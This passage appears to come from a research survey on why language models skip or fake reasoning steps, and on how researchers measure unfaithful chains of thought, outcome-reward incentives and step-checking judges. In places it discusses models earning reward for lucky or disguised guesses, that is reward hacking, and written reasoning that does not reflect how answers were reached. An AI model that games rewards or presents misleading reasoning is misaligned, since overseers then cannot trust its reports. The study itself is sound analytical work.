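In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) found a change in the opposite direction. They trained a 12-layer transformer on invented facts about 1,000 entities. In one task, the model gets a list such as Alice, Bob and Chloe and has to name the tallest. It writes their heights (65, 72 and 68) and then the answer, Bob. The test used entities that had never appeared in a training comparison, though their individual facts had appeared in training.

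They measured an "unfaithfulness gap", which is final-answer accuracy minus full-sequence accuracy. An output counts toward full-sequence accuracy only if both its steps and its answer are right. If 70% of outputs have the right answer but only 50% also have the right steps, the gap is 20 percentage points.

Early in training, the gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy was near zero because the model could get neither right. The gap grew as the model began to give right answers after wrong steps, then closed as the steps improved. It was larger and took longer to close on harder problems, which had more entities to compare or sort. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that stopping training too early can leave a model that gives correct answers with flawed reasoning.

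Luck may explain part of the gap, since a model that picks one of three names at random is right a third of the time, regardless of the heights it has written. Scoring in the sorting task also widens the gap, because the final answer earned partial credit but the full sequence did not.

Longer training probably helped here and did harm in the arithmetic study because the training steps differed in quality. Pengmei and colleagues trained on steps that were always correct, so training gave no advantage to ignoring them. The arithmetic models also used their steps when the training data were correct, and skipped them only when the training steps were wrong often enough.

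The two studies also measured different things. A closed gap shows that the steps and the answer are both right, but the model could still have reached the answer without using the steps. Pengmei and colleagues traced which internal states the answer depended on. For models that wrote steps, they found no clear dependence on particular tokens in the comparison and sorting tasks. Only an intervention, such as changing a height in the written steps, could show whether the answer depends on those steps.

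### Teaching a model to skip

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to skip steps. Liu and colleagues repeatedly trained an equation-solving model on its own successful short solutions, mixed with complete ones. Each solution came with an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps". After five rounds, they trained a fresh model on the mixture without these instructions, so that its training, rather than an instruction, determined when it skipped steps.

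They tried this on algebra with unfamiliar symbols, on addition, and on following a list of turns to find the final direction. The harder test problems were longer than any in the training data. These are the results for Llama 2, comparing a model trained only on complete solutions with one trained on the final mixture:

| Task | Average steps, familiar problems | Accuracy, familiar problems | Accuracy, harder problems | Accuracy, hardest problems |
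|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 85.9% → 90.7% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100% → 99.2% | 0.1% → 14.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| Directions | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100% → 100% | 90.0% → 89.3% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

On familiar problems, the models wrote fewer steps and lost almost no accuracy. On longer problems, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Fewer steps leave fewer chances for a mistake. For example, when adding 3,909 and 641 in a full-length solution, a model lost track of the digits and answered 1,031. In a shorter solution, a model added two columns at once and got 4,550. Still, the score for adding numbers of up to seven digits was only 14%.

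Models also skipped steps without being trained to. In the algebra task, the model trained only on complete solutions began to leave out steps when problems were longer than those in its training data, and these shortened answers were often wrong. Training on correct short solutions made such answers more accurate, perhaps because the model had practised reaching the right answer without the skipped steps.

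### When taught skipping fails

The training mixture has to include complete solutions. When Liu and colleagues trained another small model, phi-3-mini, on short solutions alone, it scored 93.7% on the harder algebra problems, compared with 99.0% when trained on the full mixture. On familiar problems, training on short solutions alone worked nearly as well, so a test limited to those would have missed most of the difference.

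The method also did little for ordinary word problems. On GSM8K problems that needed up to four steps, five rounds of training reduced the average from 4.23 steps to 4.08, while accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.4%. The shortened solutions often contained errors in their intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues think these problems often need the complete chain of steps. A model can safely merge many of the small steps in algebra, but a word problem written in four steps may need all four.

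A developer can check which steps a model can do without before teaching it to drop them. In *Skip-Thinking*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) divided solutions into chunks and removed one at a time. If a small model still reached the right answer, they trained it to skip that chunk. Otherwise they kept the chunk. They also trained a version that skipped everything between the question and the answer.

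The difference was clearest in a task where the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Ada Lovelace" gives "ae". The smallest GPT-2 model scored 28.0% with selective skipping and 11.3% when it skipped everything. Selective skipping made the model only 1.08 times as fast on this task, because nearly every chunk was necessary. On a task about people swapping objects, both versions scored 100%, and selective skipping made the model 1.89 times as fast. The student models were very small, with 60 to 124 million parameters in the main tests, and scored below 25% on all the arithmetic sets, so the results are weak evidence about mathematics.

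Steps in a chain are hardest to skip when each one needs the result of the one before. To find the country where Alice's employer has its headquarters, a model first has to find the employer, then the city. Pengmei and colleagues found that a model trained to answer such questions directly got none right for new entities, even with only two links in the chain, while a model that wrote the intermediate result got them all right.

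With enough training, models can learn to answer multi-step questions directly. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models to answer questions that take two, three or four reasoning steps without writing out the steps. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Starting with easier questions reduced the data needed but did not remove the problem. Writing out the steps avoids the need for extra layers.

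## How rewards and cost pressure encourage skipping

In supervised training, a model imitates the solutions in its training data, including their gaps. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and the developer chooses what to reward. For mathematics and code, developers often use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference or the program passes its tests. The model gets no separate reward for the steps before the answer.

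### Rewarding only the final answer

In a common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several replies to the same problem and the software compares them. If reply i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to a sound step or a guess.

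Suppose a model writes four replies to the pens problem. The first works out 408 and then 369. The second guesses 369 from the last digit. The third gives only the number 371. The fourth miscalculates 17 × 24 as 418, then subtracts correctly to get 379. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the guess as much as the derivation, and discourages the nearly correct solution as much as the bare wrong number.

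An outcome reward discourages guesses that are usually wrong. If derivations are right 90% of the time and guesses 20%, derivations earn more reward over many problems. When the model can't derive the answer, the reward can favor guessing instead. If seven of eight replies are honest attempts that fail and the eighth is a lucky guess, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt gets −0.38.

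This arithmetic shows how outcome rewards could encourage hacked solutions, as Ren and colleagues suspect they do, but not how often it happens.

### Grading the steps

A process reward scores the reasoning, either along with the answer or instead of it. In the pens problem, it could give credit for 408 but not for the last-digit guess.

Checking every step takes much more work than checking only final answers. For eight replies, checking the final answers takes eight comparisons, but if each reply has 30 steps, a person or a judge model has to assess 240 steps for every training problem. The judge also has to decide which steps a solution may leave out.

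A judge's mistakes matter more in training than in a one-time count of guesses. The panel used by Ren and colleagues missed some well-disguised guesses. A model trained against a similar panel would earn rewards for such guesses and might learn to disguise them better.

Some evidence suggests that grading the reasoning helps. Mang and colleagues trained a small model with a reward that compared each whole solution with a rubric for the problem, and reported far fewer "miracle steps" than with an outcome reward. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that when developers optimise for process rewards, gains often look larger on measures that require a valid chain of thought as well as a right answer. They add that a valid chain need not reflect how the model computed the answer.

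### Why scoring favours a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a model has narrowed the pens answer to 359 or 369 and assigns them equal probability. Guessing 369 earns half a point on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing.

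A penalty for wrong answers can change this. Choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. For the model choosing between 359 and 369, the expected score is then 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At 90% the penalty is 9, and at 0% there is no penalty, as in ordinary scoring.

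Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state such a threshold in their instructions. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains false details.

However, the penalty depends on the model's confidence, not on its reasoning. At a 75% threshold, a model that infers a formula from six terms of a sequence and is 95% sure of it should still answer, even without a proof.

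### Fewer abstentions after training

Tu and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning-trained models on factual questions. They counted the questions each model did not attempt and measured accuracy on the questions that all the compared models attempted. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Reasoning training | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
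|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Supervised | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| RL-Reasoning-14B | Reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| RL-Reasoning-32B | Reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
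| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning left 63 questions unanswered, compared with 2,492 for the ordinary model, but was no more accurate on the questions both models answered. It got some extra answers right by attempting more questions, although its accuracy on those additional questions was modest.

The outcome reward can't fully explain the change, because supervised training had nearly the same effect. That training used outputs from R1, so it may have passed on a habit that R1 had learned through reinforcement learning. Formatting could also explain some of the change. A question counted as not attempted if the software could not extract an answer, and reasoning training may teach models to put the answer where the software looks for it.

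DeepSeek-R1 attempted more questions than V3 and was also more accurate and better calibrated, so more attempts need not mean worse answers.

The calibration errors are a problem for the penalty scheme. If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was overconfident throughout, an error of 0.591 and an accuracy of 17.4% imply an average confidence of 76.5%. With that confidence, the model would answer at a 75% threshold and lose an average of 2.3 points per question. Adding a line to a benchmark's instructions probably wouldn't correct the overconfidence, though training on the penalised score might.

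### Problems with no valid answer

Flawed problems can reverse the usual incentive to guess. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a mathematics benchmark with 340 problems at graduate or research level and 99 flawed ones. The flawed problems were rejected submissions that contradicted themselves, left out an assumption or had no unique answer. A model got a point on these only if it diagnosed the flaw, so a guess scored nothing.

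Each model made three attempts at every problem. These are the results for five of the eleven models:

| Model | Hard problems solved, average | Flaws diagnosed, average | Flaws diagnosed at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

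GLM-5 was the best at finding flaws but solved fewer than a tenth of the hard problems. It found the flaw at least once in nearly three-quarters of the flawed problems, which means that many of its failures came from checking unreliably rather than from being unable to see the flaw. With only 99 problems, differences of a few points between models could be due to chance.

More computation helped models solve problems. Given more reasoning effort and a higher token limit, GPT-OSS-120B solved 29.7% of the hard problems in at least one of three attempts, up from 18.5%. Son and colleagues found no similar trend in how well models spotted flawed problems, and they leave the cause to future work. Newer models are much better at mathematics, but this result is a reason not to assume they have improved equally at noticing when a problem has no answer.

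### Paying for shorter reasoning

Reasoning tokens cost money and time, so developers also train models to use fewer of them. One way is to add a length penalty to the reward, for example:

reward = correctness − α × number of tokens

Under a flat penalty of α per token, thinking increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than α times the number of extra tokens. With α = 0.0001, 1,000 tokens of thinking must add more than 10 percentage points. If the model gets an easy problem right 97% of the time without thinking, thinking can add at most 3 points, so the penalty discourages it, as intended. But the penalty also discourages 1,000 tokens of thinking that would raise the success rate on a very hard problem from 5% to 12%. A flat penalty can therefore teach a model to give up early on the hardest problems.

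Developers can also train on shortened examples. Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, took chains of thought that ended in the right answer, deleted the tokens that a separate model rated least important, and fine-tuned models on what was left. In one example, a sentence explaining that Marcus is five years younger than Deanna became "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21". The shortened version loses the grammar but keeps the subtraction, so this is closer to note-taking than to skipping a step.

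With this training, Qwen2.5-14B used about 40% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost less than 0.4 points of accuracy. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost more. At the strongest setting, a target of half the tokens, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K and from 48.6% to 40.2% on the harder MATH-500. The MATH-500 result may overstate the harm from compression, because Xia and colleagues also halved the maximum output length there, which may have cut off some answers.

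Reasoning can get shorter without losing needed steps if the model drops unproductive lines of thought. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, trained models to stay with a promising approach instead of switching to another. Average token use fell by 19% to 35% across four models, and average accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points. They use "under-thinking" to mean abandoning good ideas too soon. A model that does this may write far too much, so the fault is almost the opposite of a missing chain of thought.

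### Teaching a model to leave out its thinking

Some developers train the model to choose whether to think at all, a choice Claude also makes under adaptive thinking. In *Think or Not?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first tried telling a vision-language model that it could leave its thinking block empty on simple questions. Across all of training and testing, the model left it empty twice on geometry problems and never on a phone-navigation task.

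Another experiment used a reward for empty thinking blocks. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behavior only if the model sometimes produces it, and this model never wrote an empty block in the first 100 training steps, so the reward stayed at zero.

Their solution, TON, starts with a supervised stage called "thought dropout", in which they fine-tuned the model on examples with reasoning, after blanking out the reasoning in a random half of them. For the counting and geometry tasks, they had produced that reasoning by giving the model the right answer and asking it to explain how to get there, so the model was trained on justifications for answers it had already been given.

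The model was then trained with GRPO, with a reward for correct answers in the right format and no bonus for brevity. It still skipped thinking more and more often. Once a model has learned how to skip, an outcome reward can increase skipping even without pressure to save tokens.

| Task and model size | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, TON | Tokens, ordinary GRPO | Tokens, TON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
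| Counting objects, 3B | 93.5% | 98.5% | 227 | 28 |
| Geometry, 3B | 37% | 51% | 272 | 96 |
| Geometry, 7B | 44% | 61% | 1,069 | 112 |
| Phone navigation, 3B | 74% | 75% | 3,664 | 922 |

The accuracy gains in the first three rows are weak evidence that skipping improves answers. The ordinary models in those rows had no supervised stage before GRPO, so TON's advantage may come from the extra training. The researchers also tested geometry on the same problems they had used for training. Both phone-navigation models had a supervised stage, and there TON used a quarter of the tokens with almost the same accuracy. (Accuracy in that row means choosing the right type of action, such as a click or a scroll.)

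A geometry example shows why it matters whether a model is tested on problems it was trained on. A line from A touches a circle with centre O at B, the angle at A is 36°, and the line AO continues to C on the far side of the circle. The angle AOB is 90° − 36° = 54°, and the angle at C is half of that, 27°. The ordinary model wrote a long derivation and answered 54. TON left its thinking blank and answered 27. It may have computed the answer internally or memorized it during training.

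Models that never thought did clearly worse than models that chose when to think. In the part of the phone task that the models had trained on, GRPO models chose the right type of action 74% of the time if they always thought and 58% if they never did. TON, which chooses when to think, also scored 74%. After supervised training alone, the gap between always and never thinking was wider, at 67% against 39%.

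### A bonus for skipping

*AdaptR1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added a direct reward for skipping reasoning. Its model answers questions that take several searches. Before each search and the final answer, the model writes either some reasoning or a marker that means "no thinking".

They score answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference. The reward is

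reward = F1 + 0.2 × F1 × S, if F1 is at least 0.6
reward = F1, otherwise

S rises with the number of skipped steps, up to a maximum of 1. In the main experiments, skipping the first step counted nine times as much as skipping a later one.

Under the 0.6 threshold, a poor answer earns no bonus, but the model can still gain reward by giving up some accuracy. A right answer with the full bonus earns 1.2. If thinking makes the model right 90% of the time, it earns 0.90 on average, while a model that skips thinking and is right only 76% of the time can earn up to 0.91. The size of the bonus mattered, since average F1 fell from 60.7 to 56.2 without the cap on S.

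F1 scores here are out of 100. The last column is for Graph-R1, a system trained from the same base model on the same data but with no bonus for skipping.

| Question set | Steps without thinking, before → after training | F1, before → after training | F1 of Graph-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 13.05% → 61.74% | 13.51 → 69.20 | 68.18 |
| HotpotQA | 11.22% → 100% | 19.15 → 64.39 | 63.55 |
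| MuSiQue | 13.02% → 50.67% | 8.41 → 53.42 | 48.33 |
| NQ | 23.28% → 100% | 13.46 → 49.62 | 49.55 |
| PopQA | 31.11% → 100% | 17.18 → 55.03 | 54.01 |
| TriviaQA | 20.41% → 99.61% | 26.67 → 72.77 | 72.02 |

After training, AdaptR1 skipped thinking four times as often on MuSiQue, and its F1 rose by 45 points. Most of that gain came from the training as a whole, because Graph-R1 reached 48.33 without a bonus for skipping. AdaptR1's remaining 5-point lead is uncertain because each test had only 128 questions, and its average over five training runs was 50.4, about 2 points above Graph-R1.

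On four of the six sets, the model almost completely stopped thinking. F1 did not fall on those sets, so the written reasoning had apparently contributed little. But a model that never thinks no longer adapts to the question, and it may be hard to train it to think again. If no reply in a group contains thinking, the group provides no evidence that thinking would have been better, which is also why rewarding empty blocks failed in the TON experiment.

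On MuSiQue, too much skipping did lower F1. F1 peaked above 60 between training steps 20 and 80, while the model was thinking less and less. After step 90 it thought even less, and F1 dropped to about 45. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the model had begun to skip reasoning it needed to combine the search results. In a separate run with a different weighting of the steps, the model skipped 97% of its thinking and scored 47.4.

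Average scores also hide losses on individual questions. Over all six sets, AdaptR1 got 56 questions right that Graph-R1 got wrong, and got 50 wrong that Graph-R1 got right. (The paper says AdaptR1 gained more than it lost on every set except NQ, but its own counts show net losses on PopQA and TriviaQA and a small gain on NQ.) Some of these differences would appear between any two training runs. The researchers found the losses mainly in questions that require an exact comparison. For example, when asked which of two films had the director who died later, AdaptR1 skipped the last round of thinking and named the wrong film. Graph-R1 looked up both directors, compared the years and answered correctly.

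The correct answer in the paper's example of successful skipping may have been a lucky guess. The question asks for the birthplace of the man who voices Stan in *South Park*. AdaptR1 found that this was Trey Parker and correctly gave his birthplace as Denver, Colorado, but none of its search results said where Parker was born. One gave Denver as another actor's birthplace. The answer may have come from the model's training or from a mix-up between the two men. Either way, it would have received the full reward for a correct answer and a bonus for skipping the thinking.

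## How skipped reasoning is classified and counted

To measure how often models skip reasoning, a person or a judge model has to read the outputs and label what is missing, because final answers alone don't show it. Researchers have devised several sets of labels for this, and most of the labels group bare answers, unexecuted plans and guesses together.

### Steps taken and steps required

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* labels answers to questions that need facts from several documents. In one example, the question is who the grandchild of Dambar Shah is. One document names Dambar Shah as the father of Krishna Shah, and another names Krishna Shah as the father of Rudra Shah, so the answer takes two "hops". A hop is a reasoning step that draws evidence from a new document. The scheme compares the number of hops the model made (N_model) with the number in the reference solution (N_gold), and has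 seven categories:

- N_model = N_gold, with all hops correct or with some wrong (two categories).
- N_model < N_gold, with all hops correct or with some wrong (two categories).
- N_model > N_gold, with the irrelevant hops after the required ones or before and among them (two categories).
- The model misunderstood the question.

This was the third version. The first had four loose labels, and annotators struggled to tell concise reasoning from "underthinking". The second had ten categories, including Category 9 for cases where the model gives an answer with no reasoning (N_model = 0).

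Category 9 is missing from the final version. The reason is unclear, because the problems the researchers list with the draft concern other categories. They may have had little need for it, since all six models they tested were reasoning models. In the final scheme, the answer "Rudra Shah" with no reasoning would presumably count as too few hops with all hops correct, because it contains no hop that could be wrong. A chain that ended at Krishna Shah would get the same label.

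Agreement between annotators rose substantially over the three versions, both as a raw percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of labels and would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is 0.5. The researchers credit clearer definitions for the improvement, though practice may also have helped.

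### More extra steps than missing ones

The six models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Each answered 240 questions. After removing questions whose documents didn't contain the answer, the researchers had 1,080 outputs to analyse.

Extra hops were the most common error across the models and question sets. On questions that needed four hops, 73% of the smallest Qwen model's outputs and 45% of Claude's had irrelevant hops before or among the required ones. This is evidence that reasoning models do not fail mostly by leaving steps out.

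However, the task encouraged extra hops. Each question came with 10 or 20 paragraphs, many of them irrelevant, whereas the pens problem has no irrelevant material. Comparing hop totals can also hide a missing step. Suppose a model reads about Krishna Shah, then about two unrelated people, and then answers. It is classified as "extra" because it made three hops where two were required, but it never made the second required hop. The annotators recorded separately whether a model had found all the necessary documents, but the finding about extra hops is based on the categories.

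Chains with missing hops also rarely led to a right answer, although Claude sometimes left out a hop when comparing two people or things and still answered correctly.

The researchers then tried to automate the labelling with GPT-4.1-mini, which first listed the hops in each output and then chose a category. This was about 20 times as fast as labelling by hand. The introduction puts its agreement with the human labels at 50–75%, but the full results have a wider range:

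| Question set | Lowest agreement for any model | Highest agreement for any model |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 73.5% | 92.6% |
| HotpotQA | 65.3% | 76.0% |
| MuSiQue | 46.6% | 78.3% |

The judge's high agreement with the annotators on 2WikiMultiHopQA is limited evidence of its reliability. For most models, about 80% of chains there were fully correct, so a judge that labelled every chain fully correct would have agreed with the annotators about 80% of the time. The judge was least reliable on MuSiQue, the hardest set, where there were more errors to classify.

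### Jumps in a reasoning tree

A long chain of thought often has no reference solution that lists the required steps. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the steps from the model's own text instead. They had DeepSeek-V3 condense each chain into a numbered sketch of its main steps. Software split the chain at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and DeepSeek-V3 matched each piece to steps in the sketch. The pieces form a tree, in which going back to an earlier step starts a new branch.

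A small neural network then learned to predict from the tree whether the answer was right. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, its predictions were correct 75.4% of the time on average, compared with 69.8% for predictions based only on the length of the chain. By examining which connections influenced the predictions most, Jiang and colleagues identified four patterns in wrong answers:

- Over-branching, with many explorations or checks from a single point.
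- Step redundancy, with many thoughts about the same step.
- Direct reasoning, a straight path to a much later step with hardly any branches.
- Skipped thinking, a jump over several steps with no analysis in between.

They counted these patterns in 100 wrong answers from three tasks and concluded that both too much and too little branching are strongly associated with errors.

The method can miss the most obvious omissions. Because the sketch comes from the chain itself, it shouldn't contain a step the model never wrote. If a model states its plan for the pens problem and then gives 371, the sketch will probably contain just the plan and the answer, with no step between them to mark as skipped. The label fits better when a model jumps from step 2 to step 5 in one place but covers steps 3 and 4 elsewhere.

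### Step skipping as a sign of unfaithfulness

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two experts decide whether each of more than 1,000 chains of thought was faithful. The experts couldn't observe how a model had reached its answer, so they looked for eight warning signs in the text. One of these is "step skipping", in which a chain leaves out essential intermediate steps and jumps to a conclusion.

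Step skipping was the most common sign, at 24.4%. The next was "selective explanation bias" (19.7%), in which a chain argues at length for the chosen option and neglects the others. These are shares of the unfaithful chains, not of all chains. The experts judged 389 of 1,183 chains unfaithful, so if each had one main sign, step skipping affected about 95 chains, or 8% of the total. (Another breakdown in the paper implies about 9%.)

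The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. But this was measured after they had discussed difficult cases, checked each other's labels and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, so two people working separately would probably agree less often.

Shen and colleagues also tested eleven automatic detectors. They scored them on finding unfaithful chains of every kind, so the results don't show how well the detectors find skipped steps. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

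F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector overall was a judge model that assessed the whole chain. It scored 65 to 79 out of 100 on chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but 42 to 71 on chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Tests that alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes mostly did worse.

Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more plausible explanations, which makes unfaithfulness harder to detect. Part of the drop in F1 may occur simply because the stronger models wrote fewer unfaithful chains, since a detector of the same quality gets a lower F1 when its targets are rarer. On algebra problems, even random guessing scored 37 to 41 on the two weaker models' chains and only 10 to 14 on those of the two stronger models.

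### Do shortcuts predict wrong answers?

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* uses separate labels for answers with no reasoning and answers that skip steps. GPT-4o answered a list of yes-or-no questions about 15,282 outputs from 15 small models, some of which took only text and some of which also took images. One question was whether the output showed any step-by-step reasoning. Another was whether it took a "shortcut", meaning it skipped important logical or computational steps.

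| Label | Share of outputs | Right answers with the label | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, text models | 6.0% | 34.5% | 63.6% |
| No reasoning, image models | 8.8% | 61.3% | 52.5% |
| Shortcut, text models | 20.9% | 23.1% | 72.2% |
| Shortcut, image models | 39.8% | 31.4% | 67.7% |

Shortcuts were strongly associated with wrong answers. The table probably overstates how useful the label would be as a warning, because GPT-4o had the reference answer and may have checked more closely for missing steps when an answer was wrong. Hard problems may also cause both shortcuts and errors. The researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing several outputs for the same question, but only for nine other behaviours, such as self-correction.

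A complete lack of reasoning was less consistently linked to accuracy. Across the image models as a whole, outputs with no reasoning were right more often than the others. This pattern came from the models not trained to reason, which may have answered directly mainly when the question was easy. Among the models trained to reason, outputs that showed reasoning were right more often, by 21.5 percentage points.

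The "lucky guess" label applies only to correct answers, so it can't be used to predict wrong ones. Lucky guesses made up 2.7% to 27.0% of outputs, depending on the benchmark and type of model.

The paper's figures suggest that most of the shortcuts that models without reasoning training took on LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, led to wrong answers. The researchers treat this test as an exception where shortcuts work. These models took more shortcuts there than the reasoning models (34.2% against 20.3%) and were more accurate (58.4% against 54.1%). But their outputs were right only 24.5% of the time when GPT-4o found any fault, while outputs with no fault were right 96–99% of the time. For overall accuracy to be 58.4%, about 53% of their outputs must have had a fault, so about 13% of all their outputs were both faulty and right. Even if every one of those involved a shortcut, fewer than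 40% of the shortcuts led to a right answer.

The reliability of the shortcut label is also uncertain. Pairs of judge models agreed on 84–89% of labels on average, with a kappa of about 0.5. In a manual check of 120 outputs, 95% of labels matched GPT-4o's, but the check covered only six selected behaviours.

### Judges that look for gaps in proofs

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) turned olympiad-level proof problems into questions with short answers. For example, a problem asking for a proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b could become a question asking for the largest C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds.

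A model can guess the answer, 2, by trying numbers. With a = b = 1, the ratio of a + b to √(ab) is 2, and with a = 1 and b = 4 it is 2.5. But proving that the ratio never falls below 2 takes a general argument, such as expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. In about half of the 200 test problems, the model instead has to choose the relation between two expressions from six options, so a random choice would be right about 17% of the time.

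One judge model checks the final answer, and four others check the steps:

- The toy-case judge looks for general conclusions based on a few examples.
- The logical-gap judge looks for missing justifications.
- The approximation judge looks for unjustified rounding.
- The computation judge looks for arithmetic errors.

The researchers compared the judges with human labels on a separate set of problems. The logical-gap judge had an F1 of 0.96, the toy-case judge 0.91 and the computation judge 0.80. That set included problems experts had considered too easy for the test, so the judges may be less accurate on the test itself.

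A solution counts as correct overall only if it passes all five judges. The first two rows below are from the original 2025 results on the IneqMath project page, and the others are from the later IneqMath leaderboard.

| Model | Right final answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3-pro | 68.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 66.0% | 46.0% |
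| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% |

Grok 3 mini's drop of 65.5 points was the largest among the 29 models in the original study. When Sheng and colleagues raised o1's output limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens, its overall accuracy stayed at 8.0%. Giving o3-mini the relevant theorems as hints, however, raised its overall accuracy by up to 11%.

By August 2025, the best models had closed much of the gap, which was 19.5 points for GPT-5, without getting more final answers right. GPT-5's solutions passed the toy-case, approximation and computation judges at least 93% of the time but the logical-gap judge only 69% of the time, so missing justification had become its most common fault. Later models are much stronger at mathematics, so these figures are out of date.

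### Which forms have a label

The table compares these labels with the three forms of thought-skipping. The entries follow the published definitions, and some are judgement calls.

| Label | Answer without a rationale | Unexecuted plan | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few hops, *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* | Presumably, as zero hops | If a required hop is missing | If a required hop is missing |
| Zero hops, draft category in the same paper | Yes | No | Only if bare |
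| Skipped thinking, Jiang and colleagues | No, there is no chain to analyse | Only if the step appears elsewhere | Only if the step appears elsewhere |
| Step skipping, Shen and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | If it jumps to the answer |
| No reasoning, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Yes | No | Only if bare |
| Shortcut, same paper | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Lucky guess, same paper | Unclear | Only if the answer is right | Only if the answer is right |
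| Toy case, Sheng and colleagues | No | No | If based on examples |
| Logical gap, same paper | Probably | Yes | If the proof is missing |

These studies don't label unexecuted plans separately from other omissions, so none of them gives a rate for plans that models state but don't carry out. Ren and colleagues' categories of solution hacking don't separate such plans either.

The data for a rough estimate may already exist. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, GPT-4o also recorded whether each output contained a plan, and the researchers released the labels. Anyone could count the outputs with both a plan and a shortcut, but they would then have to read a sample of those outputs, because a model can carry out its plan and take a shortcut elsewhere.

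### Why the rates can't be compared

Several published rates look remarkably similar, but they are shares of different things. The last column converts each to a share of all answers.

| What the researchers counted | Published rate | Share of | As a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-step errors, GPT-3 in 2023 | 26% | Wrong answers | 12% |
| Step skipping, Shen and colleagues | 24% | Unfaithful chains | About 8% |
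| Hacks, GPT-5.5, in Ren and colleagues | 21% | Right answers | 10% |
| Shortcuts by text models, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | 21% | All answers | 21% |
| Failures on the logical-gap judge, GPT-5 | 31% | All answers | 31% |

The measured rate of skipped reasoning can change several times over depending on which answers are counted, even if the labels stay the same. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, text models took shortcuts in 21% of all answers. The same counts give about 42% for wrong answers and 8% for right ones. Researchers who study only wrong answers will therefore tend to find more skipping than those who study only right answers, even with the same models and judge.

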